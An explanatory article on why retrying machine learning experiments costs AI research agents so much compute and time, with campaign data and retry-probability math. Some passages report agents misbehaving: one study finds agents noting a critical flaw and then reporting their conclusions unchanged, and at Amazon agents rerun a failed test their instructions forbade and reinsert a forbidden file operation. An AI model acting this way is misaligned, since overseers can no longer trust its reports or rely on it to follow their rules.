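# The compute and wall-clock cost of retrying experiments in automated machine learning research

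## Why does retrying an experiment cost more than retrying code?

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, codes, runs and interprets machine learning experiments with little or no human help. It is typically a large language model with access to a code editor, a command line and one or more graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train neural networks. Agents, like people, make many mistakes before reaching a result, so much depends on how often they can detect a mistake, fix it and rerun the work. This detect-and-retry cycle takes seconds or minutes for a faulty line of code, but for a faulty experiment it can mean repeating hours or days of computation. The retry budget for a stage of a project is the number of attempts that the available compute and time allow.

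### The research loop

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy published *autoresearch*, a small and much-discussed project in which an agent trains a small language model on a single GPU and experiments overnight (Karpathy, 2026). The project has three main files. The file prepare.py downloads the data and measures results, and nobody changes it. A human writes instructions in plain language in program.md. The agent edits only train.py, which contains the model and its training procedure.

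The agent edits train.py, starts the training, waits five minutes and reads one number. If the number improves, the agent keeps the change; if not, it restores the old file and tries something else. Many of the edits are tiny. In *Beneath the Diff* (2026), a study of such loops, one sample edit changes one coefficient of the optimizer (the rule that updates the model) from 0.95 to 0.97, and another replaces one type of normalisation layer with another.

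An attempt is one execution of an experiment, whether it succeeds, crashes or gives an invalid result. An agent whose attempts take five minutes can make about twelve an hour, or a hundred in a night. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that Karpathy's agent made 700 attempts in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. That is one improvement for every 35 attempts, but the low success rate hardly matters when 35 attempts take about three hours on one GPU. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, ran the same kind of loop at Amazon on a book-recommendation system, where one attempt took nine to nineteen hours on several GPUs. The same success rate would matter a great deal there, because 35 attempts in a row would take at least thirteen days.

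### What happens in a training run

A neural network starts as a large set of random numbers called weights. During a training run, a program repeatedly feeds the network a batch of data, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly. Researchers keep some data out of training, and the model's error on that data is called the validation loss. It indicates whether the model has learned something general or has only memorised its training data. Autoresearch reports this loss in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so a lower number is better.

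A full run is a training run at the size and length needed to answer the research question. In autoresearch, a full run takes five minutes by design, because the question is which recipe works best in five minutes. For a question about a large model, a full run may take days.

Long runs usually save checkpoints, which are periodic copies of their state from which training can resume after an interruption. An agent can also inspect a checkpoint before the run ends. *Athanor* (2026), which describes a system for research on the later stages of language-model training, includes a trace of an agent doing this. Twelve hours into its work, the agent had a small program watching the log of a reinforcement-learning job, set to wake it when the validation result for the checkpoint at step 25 came in. The agent then checked the model's answers for endless repetition and rewrote the code that generates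 practice answers during training. The old job's log ended at step 25, after 2 hours and 40 minutes, and the agent went on to train with the new code.

Every run has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices. In the experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed determined the starting values of the trainable weights and the order of the data, while everything else stayed identical. When runs differ only in their seed, the differences in their results are called seed noise.

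### Tokens, processor time and wall-clock time

An agent uses three kinds of resources when it retries an experiment. One is model tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, which its provider usually charges for. Token use adds up over a long search. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), where an agent searched for easily interpreted statistical models, the final experiments used about 70 million generated tokens.

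The second is processor time, counted in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor reserved for one hour, whether or not it does useful work. In the Amazon project, a bug in the code that spreads work over several GPUs left one of them doing all the work for more than ten hours. On an eight-GPU machine, ten such hours use 80 GPU-hours to do 10 GPU-hours of work.

Retrying an experiment also takes wall-clock time, the time that passes on an ordinary clock. Eight GPUs working for one hour use eight GPU-hours but only one hour of wall-clock time. More hardware can run several attempts at once, but it does not help an agent that must see one result before choosing the next experiment. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on research agents, estimates that an agent that waits for each experiment to finish gets through only about one to twenty candidates a day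 on compute-heavy tasks.

Repairing code uses mainly tokens. Repeating a full run may need hardly any tokens, perhaps for one corrected line, but it can take hundreds of GPU-hours and a working day. A cheaper or faster language model therefore lowers the cost of repairing code but leaves the cost of the training run roughly unchanged. In one project, Chandran and colleagues ran a小 system on a single GPU, where attempts took 6 to 52 minutes and cost a few dollars each, alongside a large system where each attempt cost hundreds of dollars.

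### A missing import and a wrong data split

Suppose an agent's script uses a software library without importing it. Python stops almost at once, normally before training begins, and prints an error that names what is missing. The agent adds the import and starts again. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that takes a project from idea to finished paper and includes this kind of repair. In the version that starts from a human-written template, when a script fails, the system sends the error log and code to a coding assistant and runs the patched script, up to four times per experiment. Fixing four missing imports this way would take minutes, while four reruns that each reached the system's two-hour limit would take eight hours.

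Crashes can also be misread. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide to working with such systems, warns that agents often abandon a method after a fixable failure. In its example, an agent ran out of memory and concluded that the method "doesn't scale". The real cause was a large matrix that the code didn't need to hold in memory. Without it, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline. Still, a crash at least leaves an error message to start from.

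A wrong data split gives no such help. *The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a case from a project to recognise songs by the band Goose. Meiklejohn had told an autonomous research program to keep training and test data separate, and the program's report showed a clean split. The task was to learn whether two recordings were performances of the same song. The program paired the recordings and split the pairs at random, so the same recording could appear in one training pair and a different test pair. No pair appeared in both sets, but the model was tested on recordings that had been used to train it.

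In the research loop, a fault like this passes every stage. The script starts, the loss falls, the run finishes and the score looks good, perhaps too good. The agent keeps the change and builds the next experiment on it. The more open-ended version of The AI Scientist marks an experiment as buggy if the code raises an error or a second AI model finds fault with the plots, but a leaking data split may trigger neither check. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found a worse problem in their own field, where bugs in evaluation code produced perfect validation scores whatever the data, and the search could then make no further progress. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) documents similar faults in the training procedure. In one case, a reinforcement-learning program computed a correction term wrongly while the loss fell, the reward rose and the benchmark score stayed stable. Finding the error required comparing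 the code with the written formula or auditing the term itself.

If someone discovers the bad split, the results of the whole run are in doubt. Checkpoints do not help, because the model has been learning from the wrong data since the first step. The agent has to train again from the beginning unless some untouched data remain for a fresh test. Retraining takes five minutes in autoresearch and up to nineteen hours on Amazon's larger system.

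The detection delay is the fraction of a run already completed when a fault is noticed. It is close to zero for the missing import and at least the entire run for the split. For stalled jobs it falls in between and depends on how attentive the agent is. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark built on real AI research tasks, describes an agent that sent more than 55 monitoring messages over ten minutes while the log kept showing the same line because training had hung. Another agent saw that a log file had stopped growing, assumed that writes to the file were delayed, and kept waiting for a job that had crashed. Both jobs held their hardware in the meantime.

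Preventing errors makes more sense when runs use a lot of resources and failures are detected late. On the system whose runs used more resources, Chandran and colleagues added a second agent that corrected each script before it ran. On the other, they let bad attempts happen and reversed them afterwards. Their advice is "when iterations are expensive, prevent; when iterations are cheap, react". They offer this as an observation from two systems, but the reasoning seems sound, because a check before a run is worthwhile only if the run uses more resources than the check.

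### When it is unclear whether anything failed

Software tests mostly give the same answer each time, and a failed test points to a fault, whereas a training result is a noisy measurement. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) found a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte between runs of the same recipe, based on 26 five-minute runs of a version of autoresearch for Apple computers. According to VentureBeat, Karpathy's agent lowered the loss by 0.028 in 126 experiments overnight. Karpathy's code targets a much faster machine, on which the noise may well be smaller, so the comparison does not discredit that result, but it shows that a single run can be too imprecise to detect the small gains that agents usually look for.

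Noise in the results can make it necessary to repeat an experiment. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes teams of agents running long series of experiments, accepts an improvement outright only if it exceeds two standard deviations of the noise. A smaller gain must hold up in a rerun with a second seed. Even an experiment that ran correctly may therefore have to run twice, whereas a single run is enough to confirm that a missing import has been fixed.

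A bad score can come from noise, a bad idea, or a good idea badly tested. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give an example of the last from a contest on predicting molecular properties. Their agent added a second prediction task to its model, and the score fell. Many agents would have dropped the idea then, but a quick check of the logs led this one to notice that training had used only 15 minutes of a nine-hour allowance and that the loss was still improving. Confirming that the idea needed more training took a much longer run with a larger model, which raised the score to the level of a bronze medal.

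### Why retries matter for estimates of research ability

People often estimate an agent's chance of finishing a long project by multiplying the success rates of its steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than an even chance of getting through 69 steps without an error. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses a similar model, in which a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt.

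*Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) reports earlier results on a benchmark of complete research tasks, from finding data to writing the report. Agents completed up to about 70% of the individual steps, but no agent completed more than 3% of the tasks in full. The paper lists eight stages in a typical task. If each stage succeeded 70% of the time, agents would complete about 6% of tasks. The actual figure is unsurprisingly lower because an early failure, such as a model that will not load, can ruin several later stages.

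But multiplying the stages' success rates assumes that every error is final, so it underestimates how often an agent that can notice and repair its errors will finish. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) examined agents that answer questions by searching and reading, and found at least one error in 36.9% of their successful runs. If an agent in the eight-stage example noticed every failure and could retry each failed stage once, with the same 70% chance of success, its chance of finishing would rise from about 6% to about 47%.

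Agents can miss failures, and they often leave the ones they notice uncorrected. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave eight agent systems 100 tasks from published science and had an AI judge, calibrated against human experts, classify the failures. Crashes and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the recorded failures. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a critical flaw in its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. The compute and time needed for a fix cannot explain all of these cases, because at least one needed only a one-line repair.

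An agent that does act would still need two or three repeats on average in the eight-stage example. If each repeat were a five-minute training run, the repairs would take about twelve minutes in total. If each took nine to nineteen hours, as in Amazon's larger system, the repairs would take between 22 and 46 hours, and an agent with one day left on its GPU allocation might have to stop with the fault identified but the experiment still broken.

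## How many attempts do research agents get?

In published campaigns, research agents have made from 26 to more than 4,000 attempts, and the share that failed ranged from under a fifth to over two-thirds. The table below covers four campaigns. *Autoresearch for Data* (Drugov, Niklaus and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searched for a better mixture of training data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chandran and colleagues' Amazon project had a large and a small system. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes an agent that improved a recommendation model on an industrial training platform. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent looked for better network designs and tested them on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

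| Campaign | Length of one run | Compute | Attempts | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugov and colleagues | about 38 hours on 8 GPUs | budget of 11,000 GPU-hours | 26 | 7 |
| Chandran and colleagues, large system | 9–19 hours on several GPUs | hundreds of dollars per attempt | more than 60 | 18% (infrastructure faults) |
| Chandran and colleagues, small system | 6–52 minutes on 1 GPU | a few dollars per attempt | more than 150 | 37% in the worst search |
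| *MLE Agents* | median 3.5 hours | about 360,000 GPU-hours used in 31 days | 4,050 | 2,798 |
| *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* | median 2.5 hours | about 2,400 GPU-hours used in ten weeks | about 150 | misconfigured launches, with negligible compute |

The number of failures is a poor guide to how much compute they use. In *MLE Agents*, 69% of attempts failed, but these failures took only about 600 of the campaign's 5,600 job-hours. Most hit a temporary infrastructure fault, and the system resubmitted them automatically. The average failed attempt lasted about 13 minutes, compared with four hours for a completed one. But the jobs averaged roughly 64 GPUs each, so the failures used about 38,000 GPU-hours, more than three times the whole Hugging Face budget. The campaign also ran 155 "variance probes" to measure the noise in its results. At the average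 run length, these took about 620 job-hours, slightly more than all the failures.

Successful attempts also waste some hardware time. The 104-hour campaign in *Athanor* used about 3,100 GPU-hours, but the GPUs were computing for only about 75% of the available time. Jobs and evaluations spent about 90 GPU-hours starting up before their first step, and this overhead grows with the number of attempts. The agents' use of language models made up only 9% of the $11,800 bill. *ComputeWise* (2026) measures another kind of waste, runs that finish correctly but turn out to have been unnecessary.

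### Nineteen finished runs at Hugging Face

Drugov and colleagues gave their agent, Claude Opus 5, a budget of 11,000 hours on H100s, a type of data-centre GPU, to improve the training data for a model that answers questions about images. The agent could select, filter, order and repeat the data, but not change the model, the training code or the scoring. Each run took about 38 hours on a machine with eight H100s, or 304 GPU-hours, so the budget would have covered 36 full runs. The agent could use four machines at once, which limited it to about two and a half finished runs a day.

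The agent was inactive while its jobs ran. A small program checked them every 30 minutes and started a new agent session when a job finished or failed. In each new session, the agent read the logbook from earlier sessions, studied the result and chose the next experiment. After a failure, it read the error logs and either fixed and resubmitted the run or dropped the idea. If three training runs failed in a row, the program stopped the loop.

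Across 64 of these sessions, the agent finished 19 runs and lost seven. Its best mixture raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 58.8% to 62.8%. The company's researchers had developed the baseline mixture with more than 200,000 H100-hours of experiments.

Drugov and colleagues explain only one of the seven losses. About four hours into a run, the data loader reached an image with damaged EXIF metadata, which stores details such as camera settings. One loading thread crashed and training stalled, but the job did not fail until 6 hours and 37 minutes after launch. The monitoring program missed the stall because it checked only whether the job's process was still running. Eight GPUs therefore sat idle for more than two and a half hours.

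The agent then had to find one bad image in a list of 12 million. It narrowed the search to a small part of the list using the time of the failure, the position of the last checkpoint and which process was missing. There it found an image whose damaged bytes matched the error message, then a second with the same kind of problem. It removed both, rebuilt the list and resubmitted the experiment.

That failure used about 53 GPU-hours, or 17% of a full run. Together, the seven lost attempts used slightly more compute than one full run if they were all like it, and nearly as much as seven if they all failed in the last hour. Even in the latter case, the 26 attempts would have taken about 7,900 GPU-hours, so the agent probably had compute left to try again.

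A more instructive mistake involved no crash. For three days, the results on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, contradicted the agent's expectations. The agent suspected that the model was answering correctly but losing points by adding explanations, so it designed two experiments to encourage shorter answers. It then read the grading code, which accepted a correct letter followed by a full stop and an explanation but rejected the same letter followed by a blank line and an explanation.

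The researchers rescored every run with a corrected grader. One run's ScienceQA score rose from 64.6% to 77.6% and the baseline's rose from 69.2% to 76.0%, so an apparent loss became a small gain. The fault was in the scoring, so nobody had to retrain anything. The two experiments had used about 600 GPU-hours, while reading the grading code first would have used only some tokens. One of the experiments was still useful because it trained on long answers first and short answers later, an ordering that became part of the agent's best recipe.

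The time and compute each run required also influenced what the agent was willing to try. Before committing another 38 hours to one idea, it read all 2,114 questions in part of a benchmark, found that 83.5% tested something other than it had assumed, and changed the recipe. But it never made serious use of a tool for generating new training examples. It calculated that a full day on eight GPUs would yield about 57,000 images, or 0.59% of a training list, and would take up one training slot to make the data and another to test them. Drugov and colleagues found this short-sighted, since several such jobs might have produced enough data to matter. However, an agent with only a few runs left has some reason to avoid work that would need many runs to be worthwhile.

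The researchers note that agents often need hundreds of experiments to find something original. A thousand runs of this size would take 304,000 H100-hours, or about 13 months on four machines.

### Two systems at Amazon

Chandran and colleagues ran more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks. Their large system learned numerical representations of tens of millions of books, which Amazon can use to recommend purchases to customers. Their small system sorted books into a hierarchy of clusters. An attempt on the large system cost about 760 times as much as one on the small system, based on the hourly price of the machines, the number of GPUs and the duration.

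Infrastructure faults spoiled about eleven attempts on the large system, or 18%. They also spoiled eleven of the 30 attempts in the worst of the small system's 15 searches. In that search, the scoring program could not process a batch ten times the usual size within its 600-second limit, and eleven attempts in a row failed before a human stepped in. Hugging Face's rule of stopping after three consecutive failures would have prevented eight of those failures. At the usual run lengths, eleven attempts take one to ten hours on the small system and 100 to 210 hours on the large one.

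One of the large system's faults was the ten-hour bug mentioned earlier, which left a single GPU to convert 70 million texts into numbers. In another case, the agent proposed a model that needed more memory than several GPUs had, but did not mention the extra compute. Chandran and colleagues found more generally that their agents treated a 15-hour run on many GPUs as no more consequential than a 30-minute test.

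The agents also repeated experiments that had already failed. On the small system, training for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, made the model memorise its training examples. The agent tried this at least six times across several searches, although its instructions included the line "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test". Its stated reason was that the context was different. The large system used roughly five attempts repeating known failures, or 45 to 95 hours at its usual run length. Chandran and colleagues attribute the repeats to the limited amount of text that a language model can process at once and the lack of a lasting record of negative results.

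About 65% of attempts on the small system were productive. The rest were infrastructure failures, repeats or tiny adjustments, but the team was not very concerned because each attempt used few resources.

### Checking before a run or undoing it afterwards

On the large system, the team tried to catch faults before they reached the GPUs. In its first design, a reviewing agent reported problems in a script to the agent that had written it. But the reviewer returned wrongly formatted messages 14 times in a row, and the writing agent put the same forbidden file operation back into its code six times before any training run finished.

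The team replaced the reviewer with an agent called the Code Fixer, which rewrites the script itself in a single pass. It runs on a stronger and more expensive language model than the agent that writes the scripts, because a missed bug can waste hours on several GPUs. In its first use, it corrected 14 bugs:

- four in the use of GPU memory, which could have led to crashes
- three in the division of work between GPUs
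- three that caused unnecessary computation
- two in the loading and sampling of data
- two in the evaluation or the calculation of scores

One was the same kind of fault as the ten-hour bug.

In one search on the small system, the agent's settings exhausted the GPU's memory in 4 of 21 attempts, and the search automatically undid those changes. Undoing a change restores the code but does not recover the GPU time.

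Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much an attempt costs. As a rough calculation, suppose a check prevents half of the faults that spoil 18% of attempts, and that each fault would have wasted a whole attempt. The check then saves an average of 9% of the cost of an attempt. If an attempt costs $760, the check is worthwhile at any price below about $68. If an attempt costs $1, the check has to cost less than nine cents, and having a strong language model rewrite a full training script could easily cost more.

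The calculation leaves out silent errors. Automatic undoing misses them because it depends on a crash or a lower score. Two of the Code Fixer's 14 corrections were in evaluation, so some checking before a run may make sense even when attempts take little compute and time.

The evidence that the Code Fixer improved the final results is weaker than the evidence that it found bugs. On the large system, the main score measured how often six recommended books included the customer's next purchase. Without a check, the agent's best score was 4.17%. It reached 5.48% with the Code Fixer and 6.90% after the team added a third agent that suggested a new direction when progress stalled. But the team added these agents one after another during a single campaign, and Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that the extra attempts may explain part of the gain.

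### What a failure costs under different rules

Researchers who test agents have to decide whether a crash uses up part of the budget. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents redesign small language models, allows each search 100 launches, with up to ten minutes of training each on one GPU. The unmodified starting program normally uses one, which leaves 99 for the agent's ideas. A launch counts once GPU work begins, so a script that runs out of memory in its first second uses up one launch, just as a ten-minute training run does. A launch that fails before reaching the GPU does not count. This gives agents a reason to check their code first, even though the runs are short.

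*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives agents $500 per benchmark to improve a language model by changing its training data, its training settings and the software around it. Every training job, evaluation or request to a model reduces the balance according to the resources it uses, and the agent can check the balance at any time. A crash in the first minute therefore costs very little. When the money runs out, however, the system stops any training run in progress, so an agent that starts a long run too late can spend its last dollars on a model that never finishes training. The agent's own thinking does not count towards the $500.

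Other benchmarks limit agents by time. In PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours on one H100 to train a basic language model to do well on a particular test, and time spent thinking counts too. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes the record of an agent that tried to teach a model to write code. Its first training run used about 203,000 examples and hit a time limit after 5 hours and 43 minutes, with 38% of the steps done. The progress display estimated that nine hours remained, so the run could not have finished within the ten-hour allowance. If the speed was steady, the display would have shown this within minutes of the start.

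The agent's first attempt was too large, and it used more than half of the allowance without producing a usable model. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and completed a run that solved 28.7% of the test problems. It then had time for one more run, with 30,000 examples, which raised the score to 37.3%.

Some benchmarks do not penalize certain failures. *Scientist World* (2026), which tests AI systems on research problems with a budget of 30 GPU-hours, restarts a trial up to three times if a temporary infrastructure fault ends it, but never because the agent did poorly. In *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, a monitor can reject a proposal before launch, and rejected proposals use no GPU-hours. The human experts seem to have learned from these rejections, since their rejection rate was 69% lower in the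 last ten GPU-hours of a run than in the first ten.

Depending on the benchmark, the same crash can use up 1% of a budget, a few cents or nothing, which makes success rates hard to compare across benchmarks. The amount of work an agent can do in a GPU-hour also varies. *Scientist World* counts an hour on a fast GPU the same as an hour on a slow one, so an agent that happens to get faster hardware can fit more experiments into its 30 hours.

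When the budget is a fixed number of GPU-hours, longer runs allow fewer attempts. Chen and colleagues gave four searches 20 GPU-hours each and asked for the smallest model that met a loose quality limit. With 20-minute runs, the agent tried 60 candidates and found a model with about 123,000 parameters. With 100-minute runs, it tried 12 and found one with 7.9 million, although that model predicted text much better. They ran only one search per setting, so luck may have played a part, but more attempts plausibly help when the goal is a small model and the quality limit is easy to meet.

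Agents do not always use all their attempts. In the main *Auto-Research Arena* tests, one method running on GPT-6 Astra used an average of only 14.7 of its 100 launches. In RSIGym, six agents spent between 6.5% and 83.3% of their total allowance. When Meng and colleagues doubled the budget for two of these agents on two benchmarks, one of the four scores fell and three rose, two only slightly. Each result comes from a single run, so the comparison cannot show whether more money helps. However, none of these agents had stopped because its money ran out.

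### Repair times at LinkedIn

LinkedIn built the AutoTorch system to create models in the PyTorch framework, often by converting older models from other frameworks. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long AutoTorch's repairs take in production. The agent first builds a model and tests it on one GPU with a sample of the data. If a check fails, the agent receives the evidence, repairs the code and tries again. An engineer then reviews the model before the agent trains it on the full dataset with several GPUs.

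The first scored version took a median of 2.5 hours, including setup, and each later repair took a median of 46 minutes. The slowest tenth of repairs each took more than 3.2 hours. A typical model needed four rounds, and the most difficult needed 17. One check is a 30-step training run that tests whether the loss falls and the outputs remain stable before the system reserves more hardware.

A successful full training job took a median of 33 minutes, less than a typical repair. The first trained model was not ready until 2.3 days after the start, including the wait for an engineer's review. These measurements cover different sets of models, so they do not add up exactly, but human review probably took longer than computation in many cases.

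Of 115 attempts to produce a model, 92 completed full training, and 77 of those met the quality requirements. The other 15 had passed the early checks, and their shortcomings became clear only at the end.

### The cost of evaluation

An attempt is of little use until someone measures the result, and measuring it can take more compute than the training. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, gives the example of The Well, a collection of 16 datasets from physics and biology. Training one model on one dataset takes 12 hours on an H100. To evaluate a new model design fairly, researchers train it with five different learning rates on each dataset, which takes 80 runs and 960 H100-hours.

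Tests of research agents are expensive. MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours on a GPU for each of 75 machine learning competitions, and one pass costs about $5,500. One pass through PaperBench, in which agents reproduce 20 published papers, costs about $9,500 including grading. Agents' results vary from one pass to the next, so a reliable estimate of an agent's performance needs several passes. Eight passes through PaperBench would cost more than $75,000 for one agent.

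Researchers can shrink ordinary language-model tests by a factor of 100 to 200, because a small selection of questions often ranks models in nearly the same order as the full test. For agent tests, the reduction is at most about 3.5-fold. For tests that involve training a model, the article reports no general method. A cheaper version of PaperBench roughly halves the cost by not running the code, so it can't measure whether the agent's experiments work.

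### Experiments and final training runs

AI companies spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

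That other work includes running experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never released. The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax are quite uncertain because they combine spending disclosed in stock-market filings with estimates of the compute, hardware efficiency and prices behind each final run. A single family of video models accounts for much of MiniMax's higher share. Without it, the estimate falls to about 12%, with a plausible range of 6% to 24%.

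The percentages measure spending, not computation. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. The larger share of spending therefore includes failed attempts, but none of the three companies' figures separate them from experiments that worked.

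## How does cost change the odds of success with retries?

Multiplying the success rates of a project's stages, as in the earlier eight-stage example, gives the project's success rate if the stages fail independently. In a three-stage project, for example, an agent might write working code on 50% of attempts, get a valid training run on 60% and analyse the results correctly on 70%. Without retries, it would complete 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21% of such projects. These probabilities and the costs below are illustrative.

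With retries, a stage fails only if every attempt at it fails. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the stage succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

In *Why Retrying Fails*, a mathematical model of agents that retry, Yang (2026) calculates the maximum number of attempts, k, by dividing the budget by the amount one attempt uses and rounding down. Suppose that an attempt at coding or analysis uses one GPU-hour and a training run uses 300. With up to ten attempts each, coding succeeds 99.9% of the time and analysis almost always. These attempts use at most 20 GPU-hours in total and raise the chance of finishing the project from 21% to about 60% without repeating the training run.

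The project's chance of success then stops rising at 60%, because extra coding can't change the 40% chance that the single training run fails. A second training run raises the project's chance to 84% and a third raises it to 94%, each using up to 300 more GPU-hours. An agent with 1,000 GPU-hours has enough for all three runs, but one with 500 has enough for only one, so its chance stays at 60% however it uses the rest.

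If the same training run took five minutes on one GPU, ten tries would take less than a GPU-hour and the agent would finish nearly every project, even though it would be no better at any of the three stages. Time also limits k. On eight GPUs, a run of 300 GPU-hours takes 37.5 hours, so two in a row take 75 hours, and an agent with three days left has time for only one.

Agents stop at the first success, so they usually use less than the maximum budget. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, an agent needs 1/p tries on average, and the average cost of a success is the cost of one try divided by p. This ratio becomes infinite when p is zero. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare the price of correct answers from different language models. For the training stage, the average is 300/0.6 = 500 GPU-hours, but a budget of that size does not guarantee success.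 An agent with 500 GPU-hours for training has enough for only one run, which fails 40% of the time.

The same budget also gives a lower chance of success when a project has more stages. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives the success rate of a chain of n equal stages as [1 − (1 − p)^r]^n, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and r is the number of attempts per stage. It notes that r shrinks as n grows if all the stages draw on one budget. Suppose an agent can make 12 attempts in total and each has a 60% chance of success. The chance of finishing is 77% if the attempts are spread evenly over four stages, 35% over six, and 0.2% over twelve, where no retries are left.

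### Dividing a budget between stages

Because the stage probabilities multiply, their logarithms add. An agent can therefore compare possible attempts at different stages by how much each would add to the logarithm of the success probability, divided by its cost. In the three-stage example, the comparison looks like this:

| Next attempt | Stage success before and after | Gain in log success | Gain per GPU-hour |
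|---|---|---|---|
| Second coding attempt | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Second analysis attempt | 0.70 → 0.91 | 0.262 | 0.262 |
| Ninth coding attempt | 0.9961 → 0.9980 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Sixth analysis attempt | 0.9976 → 0.9993 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| Second training run | 0.60 → 0.84 | 0.336 | 0.0011 |
| Tenth coding attempt | 0.9980 → 0.9990 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Third training run | 0.84 → 0.936 | 0.108 | 0.0004 |

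The agent should reserve enough compute for nine coding attempts and six analysis attempts before it allocates any to a second training run. Those stages usually succeed within two tries, but the extra attempts are worth reserving because all fifteen together use a twentieth of the compute of one training run.

*Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies similar reasoning to tokens. It divides 12,000 output tokens between five language-model agents that work one after another and whose reliability improves at different rates with more tokens. The best division gives more tokens to the agents that improve slowly, since extra tokens soon stop helping the others. In the paper's numerical example, this division beats equal shares and two proportional rules at every budget shown.

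An agent can use tokens in small amounts, but each training run takes a large block of compute. Suppose the agent has 605 GPU-hours and a training run takes 300. If it reserves two runs in advance, only five GPU-hours remain for coding and analysis. If it reserves one, almost 300 go unused. A better policy than fixing the number of runs in advance is to start coding, see how many attempts it takes, and decide about the second run only if the first one fails.

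*On Time, Within Budget* (2026) describes a planner that, before each step, simulates how the rest of the workflow might go with the remaining money and time, then chooses the action with the best prospects. On formal-reasoning and code-generation workflows with budgets of $0.05, $1 and $20, it succeeded more often than methods that divided the budget equally or followed a fixed retry rule. Its advantage was particularly large at $0.05. The tasks involved no long training runs, but an agent that has the resources for only one or two full runs is also working with a tight budget.

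### How late a failure comes to light

So far, each failed run has cost as much as a successful one. That is true of a fault that appears only in the final score. If the agent notices the fault earlier and stops, it pays only a fraction f of the run, the detection delay. On average there are (1 − p)/p failures before the first success. Each costs f times the full cost c, and the success costs c, so the expected cost of a success is

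c × [1 + f(1 − p)/p].

For the training stage, with c = 300 and p = 0.6, this gives 500 GPU-hours if every fault surfaces at the end, 400 if faults surface halfway through, and 320 if they surface after a tenth of the run. The delay matters more when failures are common. At p = 0.2, reducing f from 1 to 0.1 lowers the expected compute from 1,500 GPU-hours to 420.

In the *MLE Agents* campaign, f was about 0.05, so its many failures added only about 12% to the cost of the completed jobs.

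Detecting faults early improves the odds of success more than it reduces the average compute used. If the agent has 600 GPU-hours for training and faults surface only at the end of a run, it gets two tries and an 84% chance of success. If faults surface halfway, each failure uses 150 GPU-hours, so the agent can fail twice and still complete a full run, for a 94% chance over three tries. If they surface after a tenth of the run, it gets eleven tries and almost certainly succeeds. In general, the number of tries is one plus (B − c)/(fc), rounded down, where B is the budget for the stage.

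Those eleven tries are worth having only if each one has an independent 60% chance of success, which is doubtful after ten failures. The agent also has to recognise a bad run from the first tenth of it, and many faults do not show that early.

An agent that cannot tell whether an attempt is stuck can still stop it at a preset limit and start again. For programs whose running time depends on chance, Luby and colleagues devised a schedule of time limits that follows the pattern 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on. On average, it takes at most a modest factor longer than the best schedule for the program, even if nobody knows in advance how long the program tends to run. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) compares this schedule with a single long attempt, equal limits and steadily growing limits for AI agents with a fixed total budget. One of its tests compares two attempts of 30 calls each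 with two probes of 15 calls each followed by a reserved attempt of 30 calls.

Such schedules suit debugging better than full runs, because a lucky debugging attempt may finish quickly. A full run that needs 38 hours cannot finish in 19, so a short time limit saves compute only if the agent learns something from the partial run.

### Failures that pass the check

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k holds only if the agent recognises every failure. An agent that accepts a bad result stops trying and carries the error into the next stage. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) identifies this as the main problem in long tasks. The agents it tested rarely caught or reversed an early mistake, though they made no more mistakes on long tasks than on short ones.

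Suppose the agent notices a share d of its failures and never rejects a good run. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways. It succeeds with probability p, fails unnoticed with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), or fails and leads to another attempt. With unlimited retries, the agent eventually accepts something, and the chance that the accepted result is valid is

p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)].

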